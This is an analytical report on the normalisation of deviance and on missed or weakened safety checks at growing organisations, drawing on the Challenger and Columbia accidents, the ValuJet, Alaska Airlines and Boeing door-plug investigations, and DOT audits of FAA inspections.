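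It is difficult to say how much of the strain came from growth, because NASA not only added orbiters but also flew them more often, lost skilled staff and cut spending on parts. It might have reached 15 flights without the same problems if it had hired staff and bought parts to match its schedule. The commission's evidence also concerns the programme in general. A shortage of spare parts did not cause the joint to fail, and the commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch.

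### Reviews on time, with a looser standard

Challenger's flight readiness review took place as required. It had an event-based trigger, since NASA would not launch without it. Between 1981 and 1986, reviewers came to accept more damage to the O-rings, which a count of overdue reviews would not have revealed.

The theory is therefore better at explaining thinned checks and shifting limits than missed checks. A mechanic who glances at a wing for a few minutes has thinned the inspection. One who measures a crack carefully, then passes it because last year's cracks were longer, has done the full inspection but applied a weaker limit. A second inspector from the same hangar would probably notice the thinned inspection but agree with the weaker limit. To detect a shifting limit, an auditor has to compare the decision with the limit engineers originally wrote down.

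The shuttle programme did have some lapses that were closer to late or missed checks. The final safety review of Centaur, a rocket for carrying satellites from the shuttle into deep space, was due in late January 1986 but seemed likely to slip to February, three months before its first planned launches. NASA had also stopped enforcing a rule that managers must assign specialist passengers at least 11 weeks before a flight. Vaughan's finding that nobody broke the rules applies to the decisions about the solid rocket boosters, not to the whole programme.

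For normalisation to explain missed checks, skipping them must itself become accepted. Something else must cause the first omission, such as a shortage of inspectors or an urgent delivery date, and the rules or the people enforcing them must allow work to continue without the check. Colleagues then see that nothing went wrong and skip it more readily next time. Most checks find nothing serious, so this reassurance is common. If an inspection found a dangerous defect once in every 200 times, for example, a team could skip it 20 times and still have about a 90% chance of missing nothing dangerous (0.995^20).

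If staff miss checks only because the number of inspectors has not kept up with growth, they should resume the checks once there are enough inspectors, but if skipping checks has become normal, they will go on skipping some of them.

Deviance can become normal without growth. NASA's engineers accepted the first O-ring erosion in a year when the shuttle flew only twice. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. According to Vaughan's chapter for NASA, engineers had treated damage to the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter since before the first flight, so they classed foam strikes the same way. In the years before the accident, NASA faced budget cuts, reductions in safety staff and a schedule for building the International Space Station, and the lack of money and the fixed dates were apparently enough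 to make deviance normal.

Growth could nevertheless speed the process up. An organisation that does more work each year collects reassuring results faster and has less time to examine each one. It also takes on many newcomers, who may learn the current standard from colleagues without knowing what it used to be. Sedlar and colleagues describe healthcare workplaces where staff taught newcomers the shortcuts. However, a new inspector who has just read the manual might question departures from it that have gone unchallenged for years.

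### What a review of 33 studies adds

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but the review supports a much weaker claim.

In February 2021, Sedlar and colleagues searched four academic databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and variants of these terms, and found 147 papers. They removed papers on other subjects, papers that did not deal with safety in high-risk industries, 20 whose full text they could not get, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters, which left 33. They kept only papers that referred to normalisation of deviance or of risk, so they were bound to find the idea in every industry they covered, and this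 finding is not evidence of how common it is.

The papers also cover industries unevenly. Fourteen are on healthcare, four on oil and gas, three on rail and two on aviation. One is on nuclear power, and the review classifies it as a conceptual article.

Sedlar and colleagues identified seven components of normalisation of deviance: risk normalisation, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and pre-emptive response. One of them read the papers, extracted the passages about normalisation and sorted them into themes, which the team then discussed. They did not measure deviance or adherence to checks. Growth is not one of the seven components, and the review reports no measure of how fast any organisation was growing. The nearest example is a chemical plant where operators broke procedures to meet rising production targets.

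Sedlar and colleagues treat risk normalisation as a precursor of accepted deviance, but they found it in only 16 of the 33 papers they reviewed, and in three of the 14 on healthcare. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers. They say their model is preliminary and untested. They count 21 studies that used secondary data and 13 that did not, seven of which were case studies. Those totals add up to 34 rather than 33, so at least one is slightly wrong, but most of the papers clearly offered no new data.

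Some of the examples involve missed checks, such as firefighters skipping safety checks before entering damaged buildings and clinicians disconnecting monitors before patients had fully woken from anaesthesia. These people departed from procedures, whereas Vaughan's engineers followed them and changed their view of what was acceptable. Researchers now call both normalisation of deviance, which makes the theory relevant to more kinds of lapse, but evidence for one kind does not necessarily support the other.

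### Applying the idea after the fact

The theory's critics can argue that people recognise normalised deviance only once something has gone wrong. Engineers found anomalies on many parts of the shuttle on every mission, and they accepted almost all of them without losing a shuttle. After a disaster, investigators can pick out the anomaly that mattered and describe its history as a gradual acceptance of risk. It is also hard to say what pattern of damage would have contradicted Vaughan's account, because she attributes the engineers' confidence to mixed signals when damage was occasional and to routine when it was frequent.

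The best reply to the objection about hindsight is that NASA's specifications ruled out O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident, and engineers recorded each decision to accept it. An auditor in 1985 could have counted those decisions without knowing that an accident would follow. Vaughan was aware of the danger of hindsight and tried to reconstruct what each person knew when they made a decision. She also found much the same pattern in the Columbia accident, which happened after she had developed the theory. This gives the theory some support, though she worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, and that investigation also began with a disaster.

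People have also used the idea for prevention. Xu's *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation* describes training and tools based on it for workplace safety at Boeing and flight safety at an airline, and reports that some of these efforts significantly reduced incidents. The claim comes from people involved in the work, so an independent comparison with similar workplaces would be more convincing.

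The reply shows that an observer can identify departures in advance, but not that the observer can tell which are dangerous. Organisations also relax standards for good reasons. An airline that lengthens an inspection interval under the FAA's reliability rules follows a similar sequence of findings, analysis, uneventful service and a wider limit, but its data must cover aircraft with unusual patterns of use as well as typical ones. A comparable requirement for the O-rings would have stopped NASA from relying on warm launches to approve a cold one.

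A fair test would count how often staff at growing and stable organisations accepted something outside the written limits, whether or not an accident followed. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Sedlar and colleagues call for research with first-hand data, including experiments in which people respond to invented scenarios. Experiments on near misses already test one step in the process by examining how a lucky escape affects the way people judge a risk.

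## Accident investigations at ValuJet, Alaska Airlines and Boeing

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA's inspectors as well as the companies they oversee. It found serious lapses in checks and maintenance when it investigated a ValuJet crash in 1996, an Alaska Airlines crash in 2000 and the loss of a panel from a Boeing 737 in 2024. It linked some of the ValuJet lapses to rapid growth, but did not mention growth in its statements of cause for the other two accidents. Both of those accidents, however, show how a check can lapse without appearing on a list of overdue work.

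### ValuJet's growth and its contractors

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two DC-9s and eight flights a day. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592* (1997), the airline had 10 aircraft by March 1994, 22 by that December, and 52 when Flight 592 crashed on 11 May 1996. On average the fleet doubled about every six and a half months, although the tiny starting fleet inflates that rate. In 1995 the fleet slightly more than doubled, from 22 to 48.

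The senior vice president who took charge of ValuJet's flight operations and maintenance in June 1994 told investigators that he found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". In early 1995 he and the airline's president decided to limit growth to between 18 and 21 aircraft a year. The fleet still grew by 26 aircraft that year, according to NTSB figures.

ValuJet's apprentice mechanics worked with an experienced colleague for about 18 months before managers considered promoting them. In the capacity model described earlier, an airline that doubles every year, trains its mechanics for 18 months and has 20% slack can do only about 42% of its checks. ValuJet could avoid a shortage on that scale by paying other companies to do the work. Its own mechanics did the routine checks due every two days, every 100 flight hours and every 500 flight hours, and it had contracts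 with 21 outside maintenance companies. Three of them did heavy maintenance, including the larger periodic inspections known as C checks, which ValuJet had neither the equipment nor the authority to do itself.

An airline short of mechanics can use contractors, but it still has to oversee them, which becomes harder as it hires more contractors in more places. ValuJet outsourced part of that oversight too. Two of its three representatives at SabreTech, a heavy maintenance contractor in Miami, came from consulting firms.

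### The fire on Flight 592

ValuJet Flight 592 crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. A fire had started in the cargo hold among chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks. An activated generator's case gets hotter than 260°C, so mechanics who remove an unspent generator should put a safety cap over its primer.

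SabreTech had removed about 144 oxygen generators from two ValuJet MD-80s because they had expired or soon would. Mechanics reported that only about six had discharged. SabreTech had no safety caps in stock, so staff boxed the live generators without them. Its shipping staff labelled the boxes as aircraft parts and described the contents as empty oxygen canisters. ValuJet loaded the boxes, although it was not authorised to carry hazardous materials.

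The NTSB gave three probable causes: SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet failed to oversee its contractors properly, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Growth was not one of them, but it probably added to the pressure on SabreTech. ValuJet was expanding its fleet with the two MD-80s and a third that SabreTech was working on at the same time. SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for every day it delivered an aircraft late, and it finished the cabin oxygen work on one of them 11 days after all work on that aircraft was due. On 26 April a SabreTech memo ordered all maintenance staff, including managers, to work seven days a week until the three aircraft had left, and one mechanic described 12-hour shifts.

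Of the 587 people who logged hours on the three aircraft, three-quarters were temporary workers from outside labour firms. Only 36% of these temporary workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with 66% of SabreTech's own employees on the job.

However, a repair company can face the same deadlines and penalties when its customer isn't growing. Oxygen generators were also a known hazard well before ValuJet existed. The FAA knew of five earlier incidents, between 1986 and 1994, in which generators had started fires. The worst destroyed an American Trans Air DC-10 on the ground in Chicago.

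SabreTech required an inspector to sign a final inspection of the generator work, which could have caught the missing caps. The inspector who signed for one of the aircraft said he knew the generators needed caps. He had raised the problem with a lead mechanic, who told him that supervisors knew and that the stores department would deal with it. He recorded the inspection as complete before anyone had fixed the problem, which weakened the check.

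The mechanics who signed the work cards said they were concentrating on whether the aircraft was fit to fly. The new oxygen generators had been installed, but the old ones on a nearby rack were a hazard. A better work card might have helped. Alaska Airlines' card for the same task warned mechanics about the heat and told them to discharge every generator before disposal, while ValuJet's had no instructions for storing undischarged ones.

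### Punctual audits and missing inspections

ValuJet first inspected the Miami facility in February 1994, when the facility had a different owner. The inspection checklist mostly covered layout and technical capacity. The facility began heavy checks on ValuJet's aircraft in May 1995, and ValuJet did its first in-depth audit there in February 1996. ValuJet's rules allowed up to 24 months between audits, so this audit was roughly on schedule, and the next was not due until April 1998.

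ValuJet's audits were scheduled by time, but the contractor's work changed much faster than the schedule did. SabreTech and its predecessor did heavy maintenance for about nine months without an in-depth audit by ValuJet, yet no audit was overdue. A rule requiring an audit before a contractor took on heavier work would have prevented this. Follow-up was also slow. ValuJet asked SabreTech to respond in writing to the February audit within 30 days, but had still not received a response when Flight 592 crashed more than three months later.

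After the accident, the FAA found that ValuJet had failed to audit two other maintenance contractors, which appears to be a case of missed checks. A special inspection of SabreTech found many tools that were overdue for calibration or had been missing for more than a year, but nobody established whether these problems were related to ValuJet's growth.

The FAA's own inspections had a larger gap. Between ValuJet's certification and the accident, FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline, but the principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He tried in January 1996, but left after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. Two special inspection programmes in 1994 and 1995 also omitted the heavy maintenance contractors. None of the 306 inspections in the first ten weeks of a third programme, which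 began on 22 February 1996, covered them either. The large number of inspections elsewhere made this gap easy to overlook.

The FAA inspector assigned to SabreTech visited every week to ten days, but he was also responsible for 30 other companies. If he found a fault in SabreTech's work for ValuJet, the FAA's database didn't necessarily link it to the airline, so ValuJet's inspector might never see it.

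The FAA's capacity to oversee ValuJet had meanwhile fallen behind the airline's rapid growth. The manager of the Atlanta office asked for more inspectors to oversee the airline. Regional officials refused because their staffing model indicated that his office had enough people and perhaps too many. The model did not account for how fast an airline was growing. From about August 1995, ValuJet was training around 40 pilots a month, and the FAA inspector responsible for overseeing its flight operations had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time testing those pilots. The inspector testified that he had no right to ask ValuJet to slow down, because it was doing everything it was supposed to do.

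On 14 February 1996, staff at FAA headquarters finished a review of ValuJet's record. They found 46 regulatory violations since 1993 and no FAA inspections of the airline's structural inspection programme in 1994 or 1995. They recommended considering whether to recertify ValuJet immediately. A staff member passed the main concerns on to the Atlanta office, but neither the office nor ValuJet knew that the report existed until after the crash.

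The Atlanta inspectors independently reached a similar view. On 29 February they wrote to ValuJet that it apparently did "not have a structure in place to handle" its rapid growth, and they required it to get approval before expanding further. The NTSB thought this was the right response but too late, because ValuJet had already outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance. The NTSB also concluded that FAA staffing had not kept pace with the airline's growth.

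### The effect of looking harder

ValuJet's defenders could reply that any airline would show similar faults under such close FAA inspection, and the FAA's own figures partly support this argument. In the first week of the intensive inspections, ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, compared with a weekly average of about 44 in January. Deferred repairs averaged 58 a day, up from 12. ValuJet's aircraft are unlikely to have deteriorated that much within weeks, so most of the increase probably came from inspectors finding more faults and staff reporting them more readily. Some findings from earlier inspections were also minor, such as forms without form numbers.

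The FAA inspected six ValuJet aircraft straight after a routine check and found discrepancies in five, including loose or missing hardware. Mechanics had presumably just looked for such faults, so the findings suggest that the checks had become less thorough. However, the sample was small, and the inspectors did not repeat the exercise at another airline.

The headquarters staff had also used an FAA database that could compare an airline with its own past record or with similar carriers. ValuJet was at one of the database's two warning levels in most of the roughly 36 months they examined. Those months came before the intensive inspections, so closer scrutiny in 1996 can't explain the warnings. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of growth from those of being a new airline that outsourced all its heavy maintenance and flew 11 different configurations of the DC-9. Such an airline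 might have triggered many of the same warnings even if its fleet had stayed the same size.

### Alaska Airlines and the jackscrew

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. The jackscrew assembly in the tail had failed. In this assembly, a threaded rod turns inside a nut to adjust the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, which controls the aircraft's pitch. The designers intended the nut to wear, so mechanics had to grease its threads regularly and measure the looseness between the rod and nut, known as end play, in order to replace the assembly before it became dangerous. On Flight 261, about 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off.

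The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication by Alaska Airlines. It names the airline's longer intervals between lubrications and between end-play checks, and the FAA's approval of those intervals, as contributing factors. BTW Media gives the following intervals, based on the accident report.

| Task | Earlier interval | Interval at the time of the accident | Increase in flight hours |
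|---|---|---|---|
| Lubrication | About 500 flight hours (1987) | 8 months, or about 2,550 flight hours | About 5 times |
| End-play check | About 5,000 flight hours | 30 months, or about 9,550 flight hours | About 1.9 times |

Longer intervals made each mistake more serious. If a mechanic misses one lubrication on a 500-hour schedule, the threads go 1,000 hours without new grease, but on a 2,550-hour schedule they go 5,100 hours. The end-play check was supposed to detect the resulting wear, but the airline had nearly doubled that interval too. At the rate Alaska was flying its aircraft, a check every 5,000 hours would have been due after about 16 months instead of 30.

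The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of lessons from the accident, describes adjusting maintenance intervals to suit operational needs as normal practice for airlines. Those needs are a reason to want a longer interval, but they aren't evidence that the jackscrew could tolerate one. The NTSB's board members were much harsher, finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed the airline to grease and check the part less often "without good reason", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate maintenance tasks affecting critical parts to ensure that they are consistent with the original design assumptions and supported by technical data. It also wanted the FAA's certification engineers to agree to any change to such a task before an airline's local inspector approved it.

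Alaska's new intervals had another weakness. The airline had set them in months, so flying each aircraft more would have increased the flight hours between lubrications without a formal extension. Each aircraft was flying about 319 hours a month, so eight months came to about 2,550 hours. With 20% more flying, the same eight months would have allowed about 3,060 hours. An airline could prevent this by setting limits in both months and flight hours and doing the task at whichever came first.

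However, the longer lubrication interval can't explain the accident on its own. According to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), inspections across the United States after the crash found 22 aircraft with reportable jackscrew problems. Six were among Alaska's 34 MD-80s, and five of those six failed the wear test. US Airways had about the same lubrication interval, 2,500 flight hours, and no reportable problems in 62 aircraft. If aircraft at both airlines had been equally likely to have a problem, the chance of all six being at Alaska would be about 0.15%.

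The difference may lie in how well mechanics did the job. The NTSB's full report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), ruled out the type of grease, the finish of the screw, foreign debris and abnormal loads as reasons for the wear on the accident aircraft. The FAA's account adds that dry residue plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. A mechanic could apply grease to a blocked fitting, sign the card and leave the threads dry. Investigators therefore couldn't rely on the signed cards alone and had to consider how many recent lubrications mechanics had missed and how many they had done badly.

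The lapses at Alaska therefore combined longer maintenance intervals with missed or incomplete work. It is much less clear whether growth contributed. Higher utilisation is not the same as growth, and an airline that isn't growing may also want longer intervals to save money.

The NTSB found that the FAA's surveillance of Alaska Airlines had also been deficient, for at least several years before the crash. In late 1999, the FAA office in Seattle that oversaw the airline wrote a memorandum about staff shortages. The NTSB discusses the memorandum in connection with the FAA's Air Transportation Oversight System, a different way of organising inspections, so the shortage may have had more to do with changes at the FAA than with growth at Alaska.

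### Boeing's missing removal record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit opening) blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the board's finding that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the four bolts that secured the plug and never put them back.

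The lapse began with an inspection that worked. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had sent the fuselage to Renton with the plug already installed. Boeing's staff found faulty rivets when it arrived, and someone had to open the plug so that workers could repair them, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. What happened next can be put in order:

1. On 18 September 2023, workers removed the bolts and opened the plug. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, but nobody created one, as Avgeekery explains.
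2. Workers closed the plug the next day. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for specific technicians, but none of them was working at the time, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.
3. A removal record would have prompted a quality inspection of the closed plug. Without the record, no inspector knew there was anything to inspect.
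4. The plug stayed in place for another 108 days, although a single bolt would have been enough to keep it from separating.

This was technically a missed check, because Boeing's process required an inspection after the door plug had been opened and closed. In the records it would look like a coverage gap, because the inspection had no due date and no entry in the system. The factory could therefore have had no overdue inspections and still delivered the aircraft without the bolts.

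An event-based check is reliable only if the organisation reliably learns that the event has happened. Everyone at NASA knew that a launch was coming and that a readiness review had to precede it, whereas the inspection at Renton depended on a worker recording that the door plug had been opened. Boeing could have looked for missing records by comparing repair orders with removal records. Workers had to open the plug to repair those rivets, so a repair order without a matching removal record should have been treated as a warning.

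The NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the removal process consistently. Value the Markets' *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off* describes a workforce with many recruits hired after the pandemic and the two earlier 737 Max crashes. Many of them had no background in manufacturing, and Boeing lacked clear standards for training them on the job.

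This fits the idea that new staff dilute experience, but hiring to replace lost workers can have the same effect as hiring to grow. Boeing also failed to document who had worked on the plug, so it is hard to link this omission to inexperience. An experienced worker might have skipped the record too if the procedure was unclear or colleagues often ignored it.

The FAA regularly audits Boeing more than 50 times a year. Michigan Public (2025) reported the board's view that the agency still failed to adequately identify repeated and systemic manufacturing faults and ensure that Boeing dealt with them. As at ValuJet, the number of inspections was a poor measure of whether inspectors were looking in the right places.

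### Two limits on growth

The FAA restricted expansion at both ValuJet and Boeing, but in very different ways. At ValuJet, inspectors added the lists of approved aircraft and airports to the airline's operations specifications, the document that sets out what an airline may do, so each addition then needed FAA approval. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and described by Lopez in *Flight International* showed that ValuJet had cut the number of aircraft it planned to add in 1996 from between 18 and 24 to 14. The airline told the public that it was slowing down to "smooth out some rough edges". Neither ValuJet nor the FAA disclosed the restriction at the time.

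The NTSB wrote that the FAA had halted ValuJet's growth, but according to its own account, ValuJet added three MD-80s to its operations specifications after the FAA's letter, on 26 April, 1 May and 7 May. SabreTech had been hurrying to finish these aircraft, and the generators on Flight 592 came from two of them. The restriction may have reduced the number of aircraft arriving later in the year, but it did not relieve the pressure on SabreTech that spring.

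After the crash, ValuJet stopped flying on 18 June under an agreement with the FAA and resumed on 30 September. The FAA planned for it to start with up to nine aircraft and add up to six more within days. ValuJet also sharply reduced its number of contractors and at first flew one configuration of the DC-9 instead of 11. These changes reduced the amount and variety of work the airline had to oversee, whereas the February restriction had left its existing workload unchanged.

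The FAA set a temporary public cap of 38 aircraft a month on Boeing's 737 Max production, and the cap was still in force in June 2025, 17 months after the accident. This allowed Boeing to train recruits without having to increase monthly output. But a production cap does not limit how much rework each aircraft needs or prevent managers from cutting the number of inspectors.

There is little good evidence that either restriction improved adherence. Flight 592 crashed 72 days after the letter to ValuJet. FAA inspectors had made 131 findings by 1 May and 584 by mid-June, but they extended their inspections to contractors after the crash, so the increase doesn't show that ValuJet was getting worse. The FAA said it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing, which describes the agency's effort and not the result. It also increased oversight when it imposed the cap, so even a clear improvement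 in quality would not show which measure had worked. A better test would have inspectors examine a random sample of finished aircraft in the same way before and after the cap, and compare the results with those from a factory without a cap.

The cap is easier for outsiders to monitor than the ValuJet restriction. Airlines and journalists can count Boeing's deliveries, so they would probably notice if the FAA stopped enforcing the cap. Neither the FAA nor ValuJet had disclosed the earlier restriction, so nobody else could tell how strictly the agency was applying it. However, a fixed number such as 38 is a crude measure of how many aircraft a factory can build properly. A limit that rose only when repeat inspections showed that staff were completing their checks would address the problem more directly.

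### What three accidents can prove

| Accident | What had changed | Main lapses | Growth in the NTSB's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuJet, 1996 | The fleet had grown from 2 aircraft to 52 | Coverage gap in FAA inspections of contractors, and a thinned final inspection at SabreTech | In its analysis of oversight, but not among the probable causes |
| Alaska Airlines, 2000 | The airline was greasing and checking the jackscrew less often | Interval extensions, with missed or thinned lubrication | Not in its statement of cause |
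| Boeing, 2024 | The factory had many inexperienced recruits | Missed inspection that no record had triggered | Not in its statement of cause |

One well-documented accident can prove that a lapse is possible and show how it happened. ValuJet's record shows that punctual audits and more than a thousand inspections do not guarantee that someone has looked at the most important contractor. It is also direct evidence of capacity lag, since managers and inspectors described the lag under oath and the FAA's own staffing model did not account for growth.

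These three cases were chosen because they ended in accidents, so they can't show how often growing companies miss checks. Investigators also knew which parts had failed before they began looking for lapses. US Airways greased its jackscrews about as rarely as Alaska Airlines did, but it had no similar accident, so nobody wrote a report on its maintenance programme.

Growth's role in a single accident is easy to exaggerate. If ValuJet had stayed at 22 aircraft, it would not have been adding MD-80s in the spring of 1996, and the oxygen generators removed from them would not have been in Flight 592's cargo hold. In that sense, growth was necessary for the accident. But an airline that doubles its flights will tend to have twice as many accidents even if it does every check as well as before. To blame growth for worse adherence, an investigator would have to show that ValuJet did a smaller share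 of its checks properly as it grew, and neither the FAA nor the NTSB measured that share over time.

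## Audits of inspections at growing and shrinking airlines

Auditors can visit airlines that have not had a crash and count the planned inspections that never took place. *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005), by the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, is especially useful because it covers five growing airlines and five that were cutting back during the same years. The office was auditing the FAA, which is part of the DOT, so the report's main figures concern inspections by FAA staff and don't show whether the airlines did their own checks.

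### Ten airlines under two inspection systems

The report combines two audits that ran from 2003 to 2005. One covered American, Delta, Northwest, United and US Airways, which are network carriers, meaning that they connect passengers between cities through hubs. Three were bankrupt or close to it, and the other two had been making heavy losses for some time. Between 2001 and 2003 the five shed 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities.

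The other audit covered the low-cost airlines AirTran, ATA, Frontier, JetBlue and Spirit, which the auditors chose partly because they were growing. The airlines' combined monthly departures rose from 18,398 in 2000 to 38,156 in 2004, an average increase of about 20% a year.

The auditors read inspection records, interviewed FAA and airline staff, and accompanied inspectors to look at aircraft. They selected airlines for their business condition, which avoids much of the bias that comes from studying only airlines that had accidents, as accident investigations do. But they included no stable airlines, so the audit can compare growing airlines only with shrinking ones. The FAA also used its Air Transportation Oversight System for the network carriers and an interim programme for the low-cost ones, so any difference between the groups might come from the inspection systems.

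### More flights and fewer mechanics

One unnamed low-cost airline in the audit increased its fleet by 56% and its flights by 59% between 2000 and 2003. It nearly tripled the number of destinations it served. The auditors write that it cut its number of mechanics by 14% as it grew. If these figures cover the same period, flights per mechanic rose by about 85% (1.59/0.86 = 1.85).

The true increase in flights per mechanic may be smaller. Elsewhere, the DOT Office of Inspector General describes what looks like the same airline growing from 29 to 37 aircraft in 2002, then cutting 44 mechanics (also 14%) the next year. The airline may therefore have hired mechanics before it cut them. If the number of mechanics had grown by 20% by 2002, for example, the airline would have ended 2003 with slightly more mechanics than in 2000, and flights per mechanic would have risen by about 54%.

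Outsourcing could explain part of the increase, because contractors may have taken over work that the airline's own mechanics used to do. To keep each mechanic's workload constant with 85% more flights, in-house work per flight would have had to fall by 46%. None of the four low-cost airlines with figures for both 2002 and 2004 outsourced that much additional work between those years. JetBlue came closest, raising the outsourced share of its maintenance spending from 39% to 63%, which cut the in-house share by about 39%. AirTran cut its in-house share by about 22%. However, spending is only a rough guide to hours of work, and these figures start two years later than the growth figures.

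The auditors accepted that new aircraft might need less maintenance. If outsourcing on AirTran's scale had been combined with aircraft that needed 30% less work (an invented figure), each mechanic would have had about as much to do in 2003 as in 2000. The ratio therefore justifies examining the airline's staffing but doesn't prove that mechanics had too much work. FAA inspectors never assessed whether enough trained mechanics remained.

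At the maintenance facility of the airline that had cut 44 mechanics, the auditors found that mechanics had signed for testing and tagging they had not done, and that parts past their shelf life were still available for use. They judged that none of this endangered a flight. At another low-cost airline, pilots had made errors in four of five weight and balance calculations, and the employee who should have checked the calculations hadn't had time. These are lapses in the airlines' own checks, but a few visits can't show whether they had become more common with growth. The auditors connected the unchecked calculations with short stops between flights, which airlines can introduce without growing.

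Inspectors responsible for three of the five low-cost airlines did not focus on the risks of growth. Under FAA guidance, a fleet increase of 10–15% a year was high, but inspectors regarded the 28% increase in 2002 as steady growth. The guidance also recommended obtaining an airline's growth plan, but no rule required the airline to provide one.

Inspectors responded more strongly to bankruptcy. They increased their surveillance of the three network carriers in or near bankruptcy, but not of the other two, which had lost $4.2 billion over three years. A bankruptcy filing is a dated event that makes the news, so it can prompt more inspections. Growth usually involves no such event, so an inspector who sees a few more aircraft arrive every month may never have an obvious moment to revise the plan.

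The auditors also found a gap in inspection coverage like the one at ValuJet. For a growing airline that outsourced more than 40% of its maintenance spending, inspectors planned only nine visits to contractors in a year, and they had never visited a new contractor that did heavy maintenance. Inspectors planned even fewer visits, seven, for a shrinking network carrier that outsourced more than half of its maintenance spending.

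### Unfinished inspections at the network carriers

In the 2003 fiscal year, which ran from October 2002 to September 2003, FAA inspectors left 938 of 3,541 planned inspections of the five network carriers unfinished. The DOT Office of Inspector General gives these figures for each office:

| FAA office for | Planned inspections | Not completed | Share not completed | Not completed in areas marked as risky |
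|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 | 42% | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 | 40% | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 | 27% | 78 |
| Northwest | 834 | 147 | 18% | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 | 15% | 130 |
| Total | 3,541 | 938 | 26% | 516 |

Of the unfinished inspections, 516, or 55%, were in areas that inspectors had already marked as risky. This figure alone can't show whether inspectors avoided the most important work, because skipping inspections at random would give the same result if 55% of all planned inspections were in risky areas. The US Airways office might have put off only inspections in risky areas, or it might have marked nearly every area as risky.

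Better evidence of poor priorities comes from one office where inspectors checked how the airline reported maintenance information but left more important inspections unfinished, including those of deferred repairs and of tasks that a second person at the airline must inspect. The oversight system had no process for putting the riskiest of these inspections first.

The table also leaves out unplanned inspections, which FAA staff used heavily at the three airlines in or near bankruptcy. Total inspections at those airlines may therefore have fallen much less than the table suggests, or even risen.

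Inspectors also sometimes completed inspections without finding problems that existed. At one network carrier, they visited two major maintenance facilities 12 times in the year to complete five inspections of repair staff's qualifications. They missed employees who were approving repairs without being qualified to do so, in two instances for 10 months.

FAA managers and senior inspectors gave three main reasons for the shortfall. They said that they had too few staff, that a temporary federal budget had stopped inspectors from travelling for half the year, and that one airline had become simpler and needed fewer inspections. The auditors noted that headquarters had told offices to restrict administrative travel but not inspection travel. They also found that some offices had never assigned certain inspections to anyone or had wrongly written them off as "not applicable". None of the five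 offices had followed the FAA's procedure for requesting more resources.

The report gives no completion figures for the five growing airlines, so the 26% can't show whether FAA inspectors were further behind at shrinking airlines than at growing ones.

The auditors did publish one inspection measure for all ten airlines, the share of inspectors' working time spent on night inspections. Night inspections matter because airlines did as much as 90% of their maintenance overnight at some locations. In one quarter of 2003, the share was 2.8% for the growing airlines combined and 2.6% for the shrinking ones. Frontier accounts for two-thirds of the growing group's night hours, and without it that group's share falls to about 1.3%. With so few airlines, neither comparison is good evidence that growth affected night inspections. The FAA objected that the auditors had divided by all working time instead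 of time spent inspecting, but it had no accurate record of inspection time.

### Why some inspectors didn't want to record risks

Inspectors planned each year's work with a software tool that set a minimum number of inspections and could add more when they recorded a risk. Some told the auditors that the tool already generated more inspections than they could do in a year. Inspectors for three network carriers and two low-cost airlines were reluctant to identify risks for this reason. At the two low-cost airlines, this reluctance arose in the last quarter of the fiscal year, when there was little time to finish extra inspections.

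Comparing offices by completion rate gives inspectors an incentive not to record risks. Suppose an office has 100 planned inspections and enough staff for 80, so it completes 80%. If its inspectors record every risk they know about and the tool adds 20 inspections, the office will complete only 67% while doing the same amount of work. This incentive may explain why some inspectors didn't list growth as a risk, though others apparently didn't recognise it as one.

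Recording risks often had little effect on the inspection plan, which gave inspectors another reason not to record them. Over two fiscal years, inspectors for the network carriers planned no extra inspections in 48% of the areas where they had identified risks, and in some of these they planned fewer. For critical areas, the tool recommended only one more inspection than normal, whether the risk score was 16% or 100%.

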